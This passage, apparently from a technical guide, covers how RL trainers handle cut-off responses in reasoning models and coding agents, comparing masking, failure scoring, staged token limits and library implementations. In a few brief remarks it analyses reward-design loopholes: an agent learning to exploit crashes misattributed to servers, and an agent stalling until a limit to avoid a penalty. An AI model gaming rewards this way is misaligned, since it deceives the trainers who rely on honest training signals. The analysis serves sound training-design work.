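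ScaleRL interrupts each response at most once, at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens. The inserted text begins "Okay, time is up", and the model then has about 2,000 tokens for its solution. Khatri and colleagues compared these interruptions with a length penalty like DAPO's in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours and found no clear difference in final accuracy. The gap was within the 0.02 margin of error that they estimated from three repeated runs.

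Forcing an answer didn't eliminate cut-off responses either. The researchers' first recipe also used interruptions, yet more than 10% of its responses eventually ran over the limit, and training became unstable. With the finished recipe, the rate stayed below 5% for over 90% of training, and below 2% with Scout, a much larger model. The researchers suggest that larger models follow the instruction to stop more reliably. A run that forces answers therefore still needs a rule for responses that ignore the instruction or reach the limit while writing the answer. Scoring them as failures makes sense, because the model has had a chance to answer.

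### Telling the model how much is left

A model that may have to answer at any moment should keep a good guess ready, but it can't plan for a deadline it doesn't know about. The trainer can tell it the limit, much as Pardo and colleagues gave their robots a clock. One way is to put the number of tokens in the prompt, which leaves the model to keep count itself. Another is to have the program keep count and insert markers along the way, as BudgetThinker does. The program must then insert the same markers when people use the model, and the trainer should leave them out of the loss, as with the stop-thinking phrase.

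To train a model to work within a limit, the program draws a limit for each prompt, tells the model, and enforces it. All responses in a group should have the same limit. Suppose half the responses in a group have a limit of 2,000 tokens and succeed 20% of the time, while the other half have a limit of 16,000 and succeed 60% of the time. The group average is 0.4, so the first half get an average advantage of −0.2 just because their limit is lower. With one limit per group, the model learns which approach works best within that limit.

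*Your Models Have Thought Enough* notes that it is hard to choose the right stated budget for problems of different difficulty. Qi and colleagues add that people often don't know in advance how much thinking they need. With an interruptible model, they can look at an early answer and let the model continue the same reasoning if they aren't satisfied. An online service can also cut reasoning short when it is busy.

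Teaching a model to stop on time is also easier than teaching it to pace itself. Hermes 4 learned, without any markers, to stop before its context ran out, which suggests that a model can keep rough count of a fixed limit. A model that paced itself would work differently from the start, for example by choosing a quick method when given 2,000 tokens and a thorough one when given 16,000. The results for Hermes 4, AnytimeReasoner and ScaleRL can't show this, because the models weren't told their budgets.

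A simple test would show whether a model uses a stated token budget to plan or, at most, to decide when to stop. Researchers could tell the model in one set of attempts that it has 2,000 tokens and in another that it has 16,000, then force an answer after 2,000 tokens in both. If the first set is more accurate, the model is using the stated budget to plan. If both sets are equally accurate, the budget affects at most when the model stops.

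## Matching the treatment to the gap between training and deployment limits

Many training runs start with a short token limit, such as 8K tokens, which researchers raise in steps as the model improves. They have to choose a treatment for cut-off responses at each stage, and the best choice may change as the limit rises.

The theory of time limits suggests scoring a cut-off response as a failure if the training limit equals the deployment limit, and using another treatment, in practice usually masking, if the training limit is shorter. Runs with several stages are a good test of this rule because the training limit moves closer to the deployment limit at each stage.

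### Raising the limit in stages

Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced this schedule for reasoning models in *DeepScaleR*, mainly to save compute. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with a limit of 8K tokens for 1,040 steps, 16K until step 1,520, and 24K after that. The run took 3,800 GPU-hours. They estimated that about 8,000 steps at 32K or more would have taken at least 70,000, though part of that difference probably comes from the larger number of steps. The model's AIME 2024 score reached 33%, 38% and 43% in the three stages. The model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, lists a reward of 0 for any incorrect or badly formatted answer, so a response with no answer presumably received 0 at every stage. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) uses the same approach to teach the model to be concise.

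He et al. tested the schedule by comparing two runs that both scored truncated outputs as failures. One run had a limit of 16K tokens from the start, and the other had a limit of 8K for 540 steps and then 16K. Both reached about 60% on AIME 2024, but the staged run took roughly 100 fewer hours over 1,000 training steps.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports that the short stage also improved the final result for a 7-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. After training at 16K, the model scored 56.7% on AIME 2025 if it had first trained at 8K and 51.8% if it hadn't. Yet the 8K stage itself had lowered the score from 48.4% to 44.6%, while the average response shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000. The researchers suspect that the model had copied reasoning too long for its size from a much larger model, and that it used 16K tokens better once it had learned to reason more briefly.

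A drop in accuracy during a short stage is therefore weak evidence that the treatment is wrong. Training can also move to the next stage before the score recovers. Ending the 8K stage after 1,200, 1,600 or 2,300 steps led to AIME 2025 scores of 56.7%, 56.7% and 54.8%, respectively, after the 16K stage. A model can quickly make use of a longer limit. In the earlier *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), responses grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens within 500 steps of the move from 8K to 16K, and the AIME 2024 score rose from 55% to 62%.

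### Masking and failure scoring at four limits

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* also compares masking with failure scoring at each stage of maths training, testing the models at 32K every time:

- At 8K, about 30% of responses hit the limit at the start, and masking gave a clear benefit.
- At 16K, masking still helped, but less.
- At 24K, the two treatments performed almost equally.
- At 32K, the same limit as in the tests, failure scoring did better.

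The rule predicts this pattern, which also agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that masking helped a base model at 8K but had lost most of its benefit by 20K.

The researchers also tested both models from the 32K stage with a 64K limit. All scores are percentages, and the LiveCodeBench scores measure how well the maths training carried over to programming.

| Benchmark | Masking, 32K test | Failure scoring, 32K test | Masking, 64K test | Failure scoring, 64K test |
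|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The 1.2-point lead on AIME 2024 could easily be luck. Each score averages 64 attempts at 30 problems and has a standard deviation of 0.7 points from sampling, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1 point. The lead of about 3 points on LiveCodeBench v6 is more convincing because it appeared at both test limits. But each treatment had only one training run, and another pair of runs might have come out differently.

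The 64K results go against the rule. The training limit was only half the test limit, so masking should have done better, but failure scoring led on all four benchmarks. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* attributes the 32K result to failure scoring teaching the model to fit its responses into the limit. That could explain the maths scores, where the lead shrank at 64K, but not the LiveCodeBench v6 scores, where the lead was the same at both limits.

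Every stage after the first started from a model trained with masking, which also weakens the comparison. Failure scoring may have worked well at 32K because three stages of masking had left the model wordier than it needed to be. A run that had scored cut-off responses as failures from the start might have had less to gain at 32K. The problems also became harder from stage to stage, so the limit wasn't the only difference between 8K and 32K.

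### Does masking prepare a model for longer limits?

The strongest claim for masking comes from DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter coding model that Agentica, a Berkeley research group, trained with the company Together AI. According to the original post by Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025), the limit rose from 16K to 32K at step 180. The trainer masked cut-off responses, and the model card, Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, credits the mask for the model's ability to use 64K tokens after training with at most 32K. It gives these LiveCodeBench scores:

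| Model | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| DeepCoder | 45.6 | 57.9 | 60.6 |

Raising the limit from 32K to 64K improved DeepCoder's score by 2.7 points but did not improve the score of the model it started from. Testing whether the mask caused this difference would require comparing DeepCoder with a model trained without the mask, because any training that made responses longer might have had the same effect. The Decoder reports that the average response grew from 8,000 to about 17,500 tokens during training. A model that writes longer responses will leave more of them unfinished at 32K, so it has more to gain from a higher limit.

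*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* includes the missing control. Raising the output limit from 32K to 64K tokens added 2.2 points to the masked model's AIME 2024 score and 1.6 to the unmasked model's. On AIME 2025, the gains were 2.2 and 1.3. The masked model benefited more from the extra tokens, consistent with Agentica's claim, but it scored lower than the unmasked model at both limits.

Training lowered DeepCoder's score at a 16K-token limit by 4.6 points, because many of its responses no longer fit. Anyone whose users have a short limit risks a similar drop.

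### Why failure scoring at 8K did so little harm

The run that He and colleagues describe is the clearest exception to the rule. About 40% of responses hit the 8K training limit at first, yet at 32K the model trained by scoring cut-off responses as failures was as accurate as those trained with either form of masking. Its reasoning also grew longer again once the training limit rose.

The way GRPO computes advantages may explain much of this. A group with no correct response has no effect on the model, so scoring a cut-off response as a failure can lower its probability only if another response to the same problem reached the right answer within the limit. Failure scoring therefore doesn't penalise long attempts at problems that the model can't solve in 8K tokens, and when it does penalise long reasoning, it also reinforces a shorter solution.

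This protection is incomplete, because a model that learns to be brief on easy problems may also become too brief on hard ones. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) shortened responses in another way, by training a model to match its own behaviour when shown the solution. This made the model much worse at unfamiliar maths problems. Later training stages with a higher limit give a model a chance to recover longer reasoning. DeepScaleR, for example, began with a short limit and then raised it twice. *SIRI* (2025), which alternates compression with ordinary training, reports that other methods for shortening responses reach much lower accuracy than DeepScaleR.

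None of this explains why masking helped at 8K in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. The researchers attribute the benefit to the wrong rewards that failure scoring gives when 30% of responses hit the limit. He and colleagues had more cut-off responses than that and saw no benefit, so the truncation rate can't be the whole answer. The two experiments differed in several other ways:

- The starting model in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* was stronger, at 62.0% on AIME 2024 compared with 55.5% for the one that He and colleagues used.
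- *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* used fairly easy problems at 8K, most of which DeepSeek-R1 could answer in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. He and colleagues had selected for harder ones.
- He and colleagues made two updates from each batch and adjusted the training to keep the model's word choices varied. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* made one update per batch.

The timing of the tests could also matter, because accuracy first falls and then recovers in an 8K stage. A treatment that only made the fall smaller would show a larger advantage in the middle of the stage than at the end. Settling the question would require testing both treatments on both starting models, with the same problems and number of steps.

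### Counting the responses that failure scoring gets wrong

The gap between the two limits is a poor guide by itself, because it doesn't show how many responses would have used the extra tokens successfully. A better measure is the share of all responses that reach the training limit but would have been right by the deployment limit. If $p$ is the finish probability at the training limit and $m$ is the share of cut-off responses that would succeed with the extra room, this share is

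$$w = (1-p)\,m$$

Failure scoring gives the wrong reward to truncated responses that would have succeeded within the deployment limit, and only to those. Their share of all responses is $w$. Suppose 40% of responses hit an 8K training limit and half of those would have succeeded by a deployment limit of 32K. Then $w$ is 20%, so one reward in five is wrong. If 5% hit a 32K training limit and a tenth of those would have succeeded by 64K, $w$ is only 0.5%.

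If the checker gives cut-off responses no credit, $w$ equals the model's accuracy at the deployment limit minus its accuracy at the training limit. Measuring it therefore doesn't require continuing cut-off responses. The easiest way is to generate a few hundred responses to training problems at the deployment limit and find the fraction that are both correct and longer than the training limit.

Published scores give rough values for $w$ on test problems. Before training, the model that became DeepCoder scored 50.2% with a 16K token limit and 53.0% with a 64K limit. Scoring cut-off responses as failures at 16K would have mislabeled only about 3% of its responses at the start, so the mask had little to correct. For the masked model in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, raising the limit from 32K to 64K added 2.2 points on AIME 2024, so $w$ was about 2%.

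These low values help explain why failure scoring still led at 64K. They also fit the finding in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* that few of the responses cut off at 32K finish by 64K.

Masking truncated responses after computing the baseline also weakens the push to finish as fewer responses hit the limit. As a staged run progresses, masking therefore corrects fewer wrong rewards and removes more of that push.

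### What larger and later runs do

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes NVIDIA models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, changes how it treats cut-off outputs partway through training. Its maths training for the 8B models has three stages, and the tests allow 64K tokens.

The first stage limits responses to 24K tokens, which initially cuts off 30% to 50% of them. The trainer masks these responses because the researchers expect that scoring them as failures would penalize long reasoning on hard problems and make training unstable. The truncation rate falls to around 15% after about 100 steps. The second stage raises the limit to 32K, which initially cuts off 5% to 10% of responses, and scores those as failures. The third stage raises the limit to 40K, and accuracy on the hardest AIME problems rises from 30% to 40%. The 14B model starts at 28K instead to avoid an early loss of accuracy.

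The recipe starts scoring truncated outputs as failures at 32K, which is still only half the test limit. It therefore follows the truncation rate more closely than the gap between the limits, which makes sense if $w$ is what matters. In the run by He and colleagues, masking before computing the baseline made truncation rise. Here truncation fell during the masked stage, so this trainer was probably masking after computing the baseline.

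An earlier stage of the same recipe departs from the simple rule in the opposite direction, training the model on human preferences with a 12K-token limit and no mask. The 8B reasoning model's AIME 2024 score still rises by 2.6 points. The short limit does little harm because the prompts in this stage contain no maths or competitive programming, so a response that exceeds 12,000 tokens is more likely to be rambling than close to an answer.

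*Nemotron-Cascade* reports scores of around 90% on AIME 2024 from each of five 8B starting models. These results show that the recipe is dependable, but not that masking at 24K is the reason, because no run at that stage scored truncated outputs as failures. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), uses no mask for preference training at 16K or for long-document training at 49K, again without a comparison.

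*Ring-Zero* (2026) compared limits of 16K and 32K tokens on a much larger model, with about a trillion parameters. Responses were nearly twice as long with the 32K limit, but the reward was only marginally higher. Responses kept growing even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly. Raising the limit to avoid cut-off responses can therefore use a lot more compute for little benefit, so it's worth checking first that $w$ is large.

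### Choosing a treatment

The table assumes a trainer with a group-relative baseline. If a trainer uses a critic instead and masks cut-off responses, it should still train the critic on them. When *EasyPPO* (2026) masked them for both the model and the critic, the truncation rate rose towards 100%. A critic trained only on finished responses predicts $\bar r$ instead of $p\bar r$, which removes the push to finish, just as masking before the baseline does. *EasyPPO* therefore applies the mask only to the model's updates.

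| Situation | Treatment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The limits are equal | Failure scoring | The theory of time limits, and a small lead in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* at 32K |
| The training limit is shorter, but $w$ is at most a few per cent | Failure scoring | *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, trained at 32K and tested at 64K |
| The training limit is shorter, $w$ is large, and the model already reasons at length | Failure scoring if short responses are valuable; otherwise try masking after the baseline | Mixed: no difference for He and colleagues, a benefit from masking in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* |
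| The training limit is shorter, $w$ is large, and the model still has to learn long reasoning | Masking after the baseline, then failure scoring once few responses hit the limit | Weak: *DAPO*'s single comparison and the benefit for a base model at 8K |
| Most right answers need more tokens than the training limit allows | Raise the limit, or continue responses in later steps | Follows from the reward, since the model rarely sees a success |
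| The deployment limit is shorter than the training limit | Finish training at the deployment limit, with failure scoring | Inferred from DeepCoder's loss at 16K |

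## Agents stopped by step, time and context limits

Choosing how to treat cut-off outputs is harder when the model is an agent, because several limits apply at once. An agent works in turns. In each turn, the model writes reasoning and a tool call, such as a command to run a program's tests. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, runs the command and adds the output to the context. A coding agent might take 50 turns to fix a bug. It then submits its changes to the code as a patch, and the trainer runs tests that the agent hasn't seen.

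In the training system that *Orchard* (2026) describes, this loop ends when the agent submits a patch, when it exceeds a limit on steps, wall-clock time or tokens, or, rarely, when the sandbox fails. (The sandbox is the isolated environment in which the agent's commands run.)

The agent can count its turns from the context, so a fixed turn limit works like a fixed token limit. The context window also fills up with tool outputs, which the agent requested but didn't write. A wall-clock limit is harder to learn because the text doesn't show how many seconds have passed, and the same actions may finish in time on a quiet server but not on a busy one. The robots got conflicting targets because of unmarked limits like this one.

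A stopped agent also leaves work behind, such as code changes that the trainer can test, whereas a maths response that stops before its answer gives the checker nothing to grade.

### A correct patch without a submission

Suppose an agent has 100 turns to fix a bug. By turn 40, its changes would pass all the hidden tests, but the agent doesn't know this. It keeps writing tests of its own and reaches turn 100 without submitting. Of seven other attempts at the same bug, three submit a right patch, two submit a wrong one, and two reach the limit with code that doesn't work. The advantages, before any division by the standard deviation, are:

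| Treatment | Right, submitted (3) | Wrong, submitted (2) | Right, not submitted (1) | Wrong, not submitted (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure scoring | 0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Masking after the baseline | 0.625 | −0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Grading the code as it stands | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Half credit for right code at the limit | 0.5625 | −0.4375 | 0.0625 | −0.4375 |

Scoring the attempt as a failure makes all 100 turns less likely, including the ones that fixed the bug. However, the three successful attempts probably contain similar fixes, and they don't contain 60 turns of needless testing.

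The treatments also differ in what they teach an agent that is unsure of its work. Suppose it is on its last turn, and its patch has a chance $q$ of being right:

- Under failure scoring, submitting earns $q$ on average and running out of turns earns 0, so the agent should always submit.
- Under masking, submitting has an average advantage of $q - 0.375$ and running out has 0. The agent should submit only if its patch is more likely to be right than the group's average attempt.
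- If the trainer grades the code as it stands, both choices earn $q$. The agent has no reason to submit, and the 60 wasted turns get as much credit as the fix.
- With half credit, submitting earns twice as much as running out.

The effect of half credit also depends on how hard the task is. In this group the average reward is 0.4375, so the unsubmitted patch gets a slightly positive advantage. If six of the other seven attempts had submitted a correct patch, the average would have been 0.81, and the unsubmitted patch would have had an advantage of −0.31. Half credit therefore gives the agent some encouragement for unsubmitted fixes to hard bugs, but penalizes it for not submitting fixes to easy bugs in time.

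The correct treatment depends on what happens to unsubmitted work when people use the agent. An unsubmitted fix is a success if the product collects the agent's changes whenever it stops, but a failure if the user sees only an error message. Some evaluations count unsubmitted work. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) scores the final state of an attempt that runs out of time or budget. *TreeFlex* (2026) grades the final workspace of one agent whether or not it called the finish command, but elsewhere gives 0 to attempts in which the main agent doesn't call it.

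### Why DeepSWE masks these attempts

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent that the company and Agentica trained from Qwen3-32B. The trainer masks every attempt that fills the context window, reaches the step limit or takes more than 20 minutes to generate. Together AI calls this compact filtering.

The first is that an agent may produce a correct patch by chance, without recognizing it. It might fix the bug within ten steps and then edit unrelated files until it runs out of time. Rewarding the whole attempt would reinforce the aimless editing, and training collapses as such habits build up. Rewarding only deliberate submissions gives the agent a reason to test its work until it is confident. In a comparison using Qwen3-14B, compact filtering prevented or delayed the collapse.

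*DAPO* masks cut-off responses to avoid penalizing sound reasoning, but this argument is about withholding a reward. Scoring cut-off runs as failures would also withhold the reward, and it would discourage the agent from running out of turns. The comparison was between using the filter and not using it, and the argument assumes that unsubmitted patches would otherwise earn rewards. This is therefore evidence against grading whatever code exists when the agent is stopped, but not that masking is better than scoring the run as a failure.

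The claim about careful testing fits the calculation above, since a masked agent benefits from submitting only if its patch is likely enough to be right. But this also means that an agent with a doubtful patch does best to keep working until it reaches a limit.

The second reason is that compact filtering may lead the agent to think less in each step and take more steps. In a training run with the filter, the average response became shorter while the number of steps rose. There was no matching run without the filter, so it's unclear whether the filter caused this.

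Together AI also found that giving the trained agent more than 32K tokens of context raised its score by at most about 2%. Few attempts that run out of context at 32K would therefore succeed with more context, which weakens the case for masking them. The finding doesn't show how to treat attempts that hit the step or time limit.

Masking is still used for newer agents. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, which documents the software engineering stages of Nemotron 3 Super's training, enables overlong filtering for agents limited to 200 turns, one hour and 196,608 tokens.

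### Systems that keep these attempts in the update

In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter coding agent on about 1,500 synthetic tasks. They gave half credit (0.5) to attempts that solved the task but reached a limit on context, tokens per turn, turns or time, and 0 to unsuccessful attempts. They used neither overlong masking nor DAPO's length penalty. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, rose from 39.4% to 61.5%.

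The agent also reached the turn limit less often after training, on 9.8% of attempts compared with 31.6% before, in a harness it hadn't trained with. Half credit may have helped, but so may a separate penalty on long successful attempts.

Their work also shows that the harness can cause cut-offs. In the first harness they tried, which required a special command to finish, about 96% of the untrained model's attempts reached the turn limit. They then built a simpler one in which any reply without a tool call ends the attempt. With other settings unchanged, the model's score rose from 8.3% to 37.2%. A much larger model scored 66.5% with both harnesses.

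No treatment of cut-off attempts would have been a good substitute for fixing the harness. If each attempt independently has a 96% chance of hitting the limit, masking cut-off attempts leaves nothing to train on in 72% of groups of eight. Scoring them as failures could eventually teach the agent to use the finish command, but only from the few attempts that happened to use it and succeed.

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) used failure scoring when training a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. They limited each attempt to 50 turns and 32K tokens. The turn limit was much tighter than the token limit, since the average attempt used 42.5 turns but only about 11,000 tokens, and 0.18% of attempts reached the token limit.

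Raising the limits to 100 turns and 61K tokens at test time increased the success rate from 79.5% to 83.2% on the standard test set, and from 54.6% to 66.1% on a harder one that includes unfamiliar apps. Scoring runs cut off at 50 turns as failures during training therefore didn't stop the agent from benefiting from higher limits, although training with masking might have led to a larger gain.

For software repair, Pu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct patch, 0 for a wrong patch, and −0.2 for an attempt that crashed, timed out or produced no usable patch. This small penalty can have a large effect if the trainer divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as in their AppWorld run. If half the attempts in a group submit a wrong patch and the other half submit nothing, the wrong patches get an advantage of +1, the same as correct patches get in a group where half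 the attempts succeed. FrogNano avoids this problem by dropping groups based on their raw test results.

Other systems from 2026 also keep stopped attempts in the update:

- *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 0 for a timeout or reaching the step limit, and −0.1 for quitting before a minimum number of tool calls.
- *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, gives −0.5 to any attempt cut off by its token limit, because its grading rubric isn't reliable on incomplete attempts.
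- *Long-MDR* (2026) penalises a research agent for using up its generation limit only if the attempt fails, so a successful agent can use the whole allowance.
- *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) rewards incomplete attempts for passing some of the tests.

Pu and colleagues argue against rewarding an agent for passing only some of the tests, because an approach that can never succeed may still pass a few. In their comparison on AppWorld, agents trained with partial credit scored 77.7% and those trained with all-or-nothing rewards scored 79.5%. Each method had only one training run, so this is only weak evidence that all-or-nothing rewards work better.

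### Which stops are the agent's doing

An agent that runs out of turns has at least chosen how to use them. An agent whose server crashes may have done nothing wrong. Pu and colleagues separate the two by cause, because an agent that can run any code can produce almost any kind of failure itself:

- They score an attempt as a failure if the agent wrote an infinite loop, used up its own memory allowance or corrupted only its own environment.
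- They exclude an attempt if another attempt on the same machine used up the memory, a server process died, or a request failed for reasons unrelated to the agent.

They remove excluded attempts before computing the baseline. This kind of masking was risky for cut-off maths responses because it removes all pressure to avoid the limit. It is right for a genuine server fault, which the agent can't avoid. Scoring the fault as 0 would lower the probability of whatever the agent happened to be doing and distort the advantages of the other attempts in the group.

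Penalizing the agent for a server fault adds noise to training. If the trainer instead attributes a crash the agent caused to the server, the agent can learn to exploit the mistake, because crashing then gives an advantage of 0 while a wrong answer gives a negative advantage. Scoring doubtful cases as failures is therefore safer.

Excluding attempts that hit a fault leaves too few long attempts in the data, because longer attempts are more likely to hit one. If a fault occurs in 1% of turns, 82% of 20-turn attempts finish without one, but only 45% of 80-turn attempts do. Making the servers more reliable is a better solution than any exclusion rule. Pu and colleagues' training runs levelled off at about 47% on AppWorld before they stabilised their servers, and comparable runs reached 73% to 74% afterwards. They can't tell how much of this gain came from removing false failures and how much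 from losing fewer attempts, and they didn't record how many attempts they excluded.

Excluding attempts also leaves gaps in a group. Pu and colleagues use the smaller group. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a large model trained partly as a coding agent, fills the gaps with copies of valid attempts if more than half the group is valid, and otherwise drops the group. Copying keeps the batch the same size but arbitrarily gives some attempts extra weight. *AGIBenchmark* reruns an attempt once after an infrastructure fault, which takes more compute but provides a real outcome.

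Evaluations tend to make the same distinction. For a coding benchmark also called DeepSWE, Epoch AI reports scores that count context-window failures and agent timeouts as failures but exclude provider and infrastructure errors.

Wall-clock timeouts are the hardest to classify because both the agent and the servers use up time. Together AI's training started 512 sandboxes at once in each step, and the combined load of its early experiments crashed the software that ran the sandboxes. An agent on such a system could time out while waiting for a simple command. A fairer timer would count the time the agent's own commands take to run, but not time spent waiting for an overloaded server.

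The grader can have a time limit too. Together AI allowed five minutes for the tests during training, whereas the official evaluation allows 30. A correct patch whose tests ran longer than five minutes would get a reward of 0, even if the agent had submitted it promptly.

### Stopping an attempt before it reaches the limit

A trainer can also stop an attempt early, as the ESPO method does with maths responses. To decide which responses look hopeless, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, combine the model's token probabilities with a critic's estimate. At each token, they compute

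$$g_t = \log \frac{\max_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

which is 0 if the model picks its most likely token and grows as it picks less likely ones. They rescale this number by its recent average and spread, and smooth it over the response to get $z_t$. Generation stops when

$$z_t > \beta \max(V(s_t), 0.2)$$

so a response that the critic considers promising can contain more unlikely tokens before it is cut short. The program adjusts $\beta$ to stop about a quarter of responses, and waits for the critic to settle before it stops any.

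A stopped response gets a reward of −1 with no bootstrapping, as though it had failed. In the theory of time limits this would be a truncation, because the trainer, not the task, ended the response. Treating it as a failure is reasonable only if nearly all the stopped responses would have failed anyway. To check this, the researchers let responses continue past the rule's stopping point. The 2.7% risk mentioned earlier is a share of the whole batch, so if the rule stops a quarter of the batch, about one in nine of the stopped responses would have been correct.

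ESPO's token savings are more convincing than its accuracy gain on AIME 2024, which was one percentage point over ordinary PPO's 45.3%. All five versions with a component removed or replaced scored below PPO, including one without the −1 penalty, which scored 43.7%.

Li and colleagues name agents as a next step for early stopping. It could save more time with agents, because each extra turn also involves running tools. But their rule looks for unlikely tokens, so it is slow to catch a mistake the model makes confidently. An agent's errors may also appear only in what its tools return. A coding agent may have already fixed the bug when it is stopped, so the trainer should run the tests before giving it a reward of −1.

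## Checking an implementation and reading the signs of trouble

A trainer can choose a sensible treatment for cut-off responses and still run a different one by mistake. Several pieces of code determine the treatment, and a bug in any of them usually won't stop training or raise an error. They are easiest to check in the order they handle a response.

### How the program knows that a response was cut off

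Generation software reports why each response stopped. vLLM, a widely used program, checks whether the last token is an end-of-sequence token before checking whether the response has reached its limit. It therefore counts a response with its end-of-sequence token in the last allowed position as finished. EasyDeL, another library, runs nearly the same checks in the opposite order and reports that response as cut off. vLLM's order is correct because the model did end its response. Few responses end exactly at a limit of 8,192 tokens, but the error could be common with a limit of 53 tokens, as in the summarisation work.

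vLLM gives the same status to a response that used up its own allowance and to one that filled the context window. After a long prompt, the second can happen well below the response limit. A program that detects cut-off responses by comparing their length with that limit will miss these cases.

Some trainers check the last token instead of the reported reason. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, in its training library TRL, counts a response as cut off if its last token is neither the end-of-sequence token nor the padding token (April 2026 version). This handles the last-position case correctly, but a response can also end properly in other ways. Forgather's *eos and generate stopping* lists a chosen string of text among the stopping rules in Hugging Face's generation software. TRL would count a response as cut off if it stopped at such a string, or if the model ended its turn with a second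 end token that the trainer doesn't check for.

The usual search for the first end-of-sequence token returns position 0 if there isn't one, so a program that doesn't handle this case keeps only the first token of every cut-off response. TRL avoids this by assuming the full length unless it finds an end token. Padding tokens don't reliably mark the end of the text either, since they can occasionally appear in the middle, as a TRL maintainer warned on GitHub.

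When training agents, a tool's output can take the context past the model's maximum length. The April version of TRL then keeps the output up to the response limit and marks it as text the model wrote, so those tokens can enter the loss.

### Where the reward goes and what comes after it

The position of the reward doesn't matter in GRPO, because the program adds up the rewards over the whole response. With a critic, the reward should go on the last token of the response, even if that isn't an end-of-sequence token. If the program puts the reward only on the end-of-sequence token, the penalty for a cut-off response may be lost, because that response has no such token.

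The next thing to check is the value used after the last token. In verl's code from July 2026, the GAE function sets this value to 0 and has no input for why the response ended. It therefore treats every cutoff as a termination, and anyone who wants bootstrapping has to change the function. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, has separate flags for terminations and cutoffs, and its GAE code sets the next value to 0 only for terminations.

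Masking too early in verl also stops the critic from learning from cut-off responses. If a program removes a cut-off response's tokens from the response mask before calling the GAE function, their advantages are 0 and the critic's target equals its own prediction. *EasyPPO* corrected this mistake. The program should compute the critic's targets before it applies the mask.

Zehnder's rules for rl-triton (August 2026) are a clear specification to test GAE code against. They distinguish three boundaries:

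| Boundary | Next value in the last error term | Advantage carried back from later steps | Language model example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 0 | None | The model writes an end-of-sequence token |
| Truncation | The critic's value for the true continuation, which the caller supplies | None | The response hits a limit that exists only in training |
| Edge of the rollout window | The critic's value for the state just outside the window | None, because the calculation starts from 0 | The response will continue in the next training step |

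For GAE, the last two rows give the same arithmetic, but they differ in other estimators, such as TD($\lambda$), which computes targets for the critic. At a truncation, TD($\lambda$) uses the whole continuation value in the local term. At a window edge, it puts a share $1-\lambda$ in the local term and carries the remaining $\lambda$ back, so the value still counts exactly once. If the last step in the window is also a truncation, the truncation rule applies.

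### What the libraries do by default

By default, TRL includes cut-off responses in the update. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* (June 2026) lists the option to exclude them, `mask_truncated_completions`, as off by default, although it also describes masking as good practice and cites DAPO. Without masking, a cut-off response keeps whatever reward the reward function gave it. This is the same as scoring it as a failure only if the function gives unfinished responses no reward, including no bonus for format or length.

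TRL's default limit is 256 tokens, and the quick-start example trains on maths problems without changing it. Someone who copies the example for a reasoning model will cut off nearly every response.

verl also leaves the reward alone, and its GRPO baseline averages every response in the group. For NeMo RL, the ProRLv2 recipe (October 2026) multiplies the reward of a cut-off response by 0, but NVIDIA sets this in the recipe's own configuration file, so other NeMo RL runs may differ. The library can also drop flagged samples by setting their weight in the loss to 0, according to NVIDIA's *nemo rl.algorithms.grpo*.

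TRL's optional masking happens after the baseline is computed, so cut-off responses still count towards the group's mean and standard deviation. In verl, a user might try to mask before the baseline by deleting cut-off responses from the batch. If this leaves only one response in a group, verl uses a baseline of 0, so a right answer gets its full reward as its advantage.

Masked responses can also remain in the loss denominator. Hugging Face describes TRL's default loss, `dapo`, as dividing by the number of active tokens, but the April code counts the tokens before it applies the mask, so each token in a finished response gets less weight as more responses are truncated. The `bnpo` loss counts only unmasked tokens. The `grpo` loss averages over all responses, including the masked ones, which contribute 0.

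A speed setting can also change the denominator of the loss. TRL can compute the loss with or without Liger, a set of faster routines, and kashif (2026), in *[GRPO] Match the Liger dapo/cispo/vespo normalizer to the non-Liger path*, reported that the two methods normalise the same loss differently. The proposed fix was still a draft in May 2026.

### A toy batch that identifies the treatment

A test with five scripted responses is quicker than reading all this code. Scripting the tokens, as vllm-engineer's *Lab 01-05 — Stop Conditions & Finish Reasons* does, makes it possible to put an end token exactly on the limit. Set the limit to 8 tokens, give all five responses the same prompt, and use a reward of 1 for text that contains the right answer:

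- A gives the right answer and ends after 4 tokens.
- B gives a wrong answer and ends after 4 tokens.
- C gives the right answer, and its end-of-sequence token is the eighth token.
- D reaches the limit with no answer.
- E states the right answer but keeps writing until the limit.

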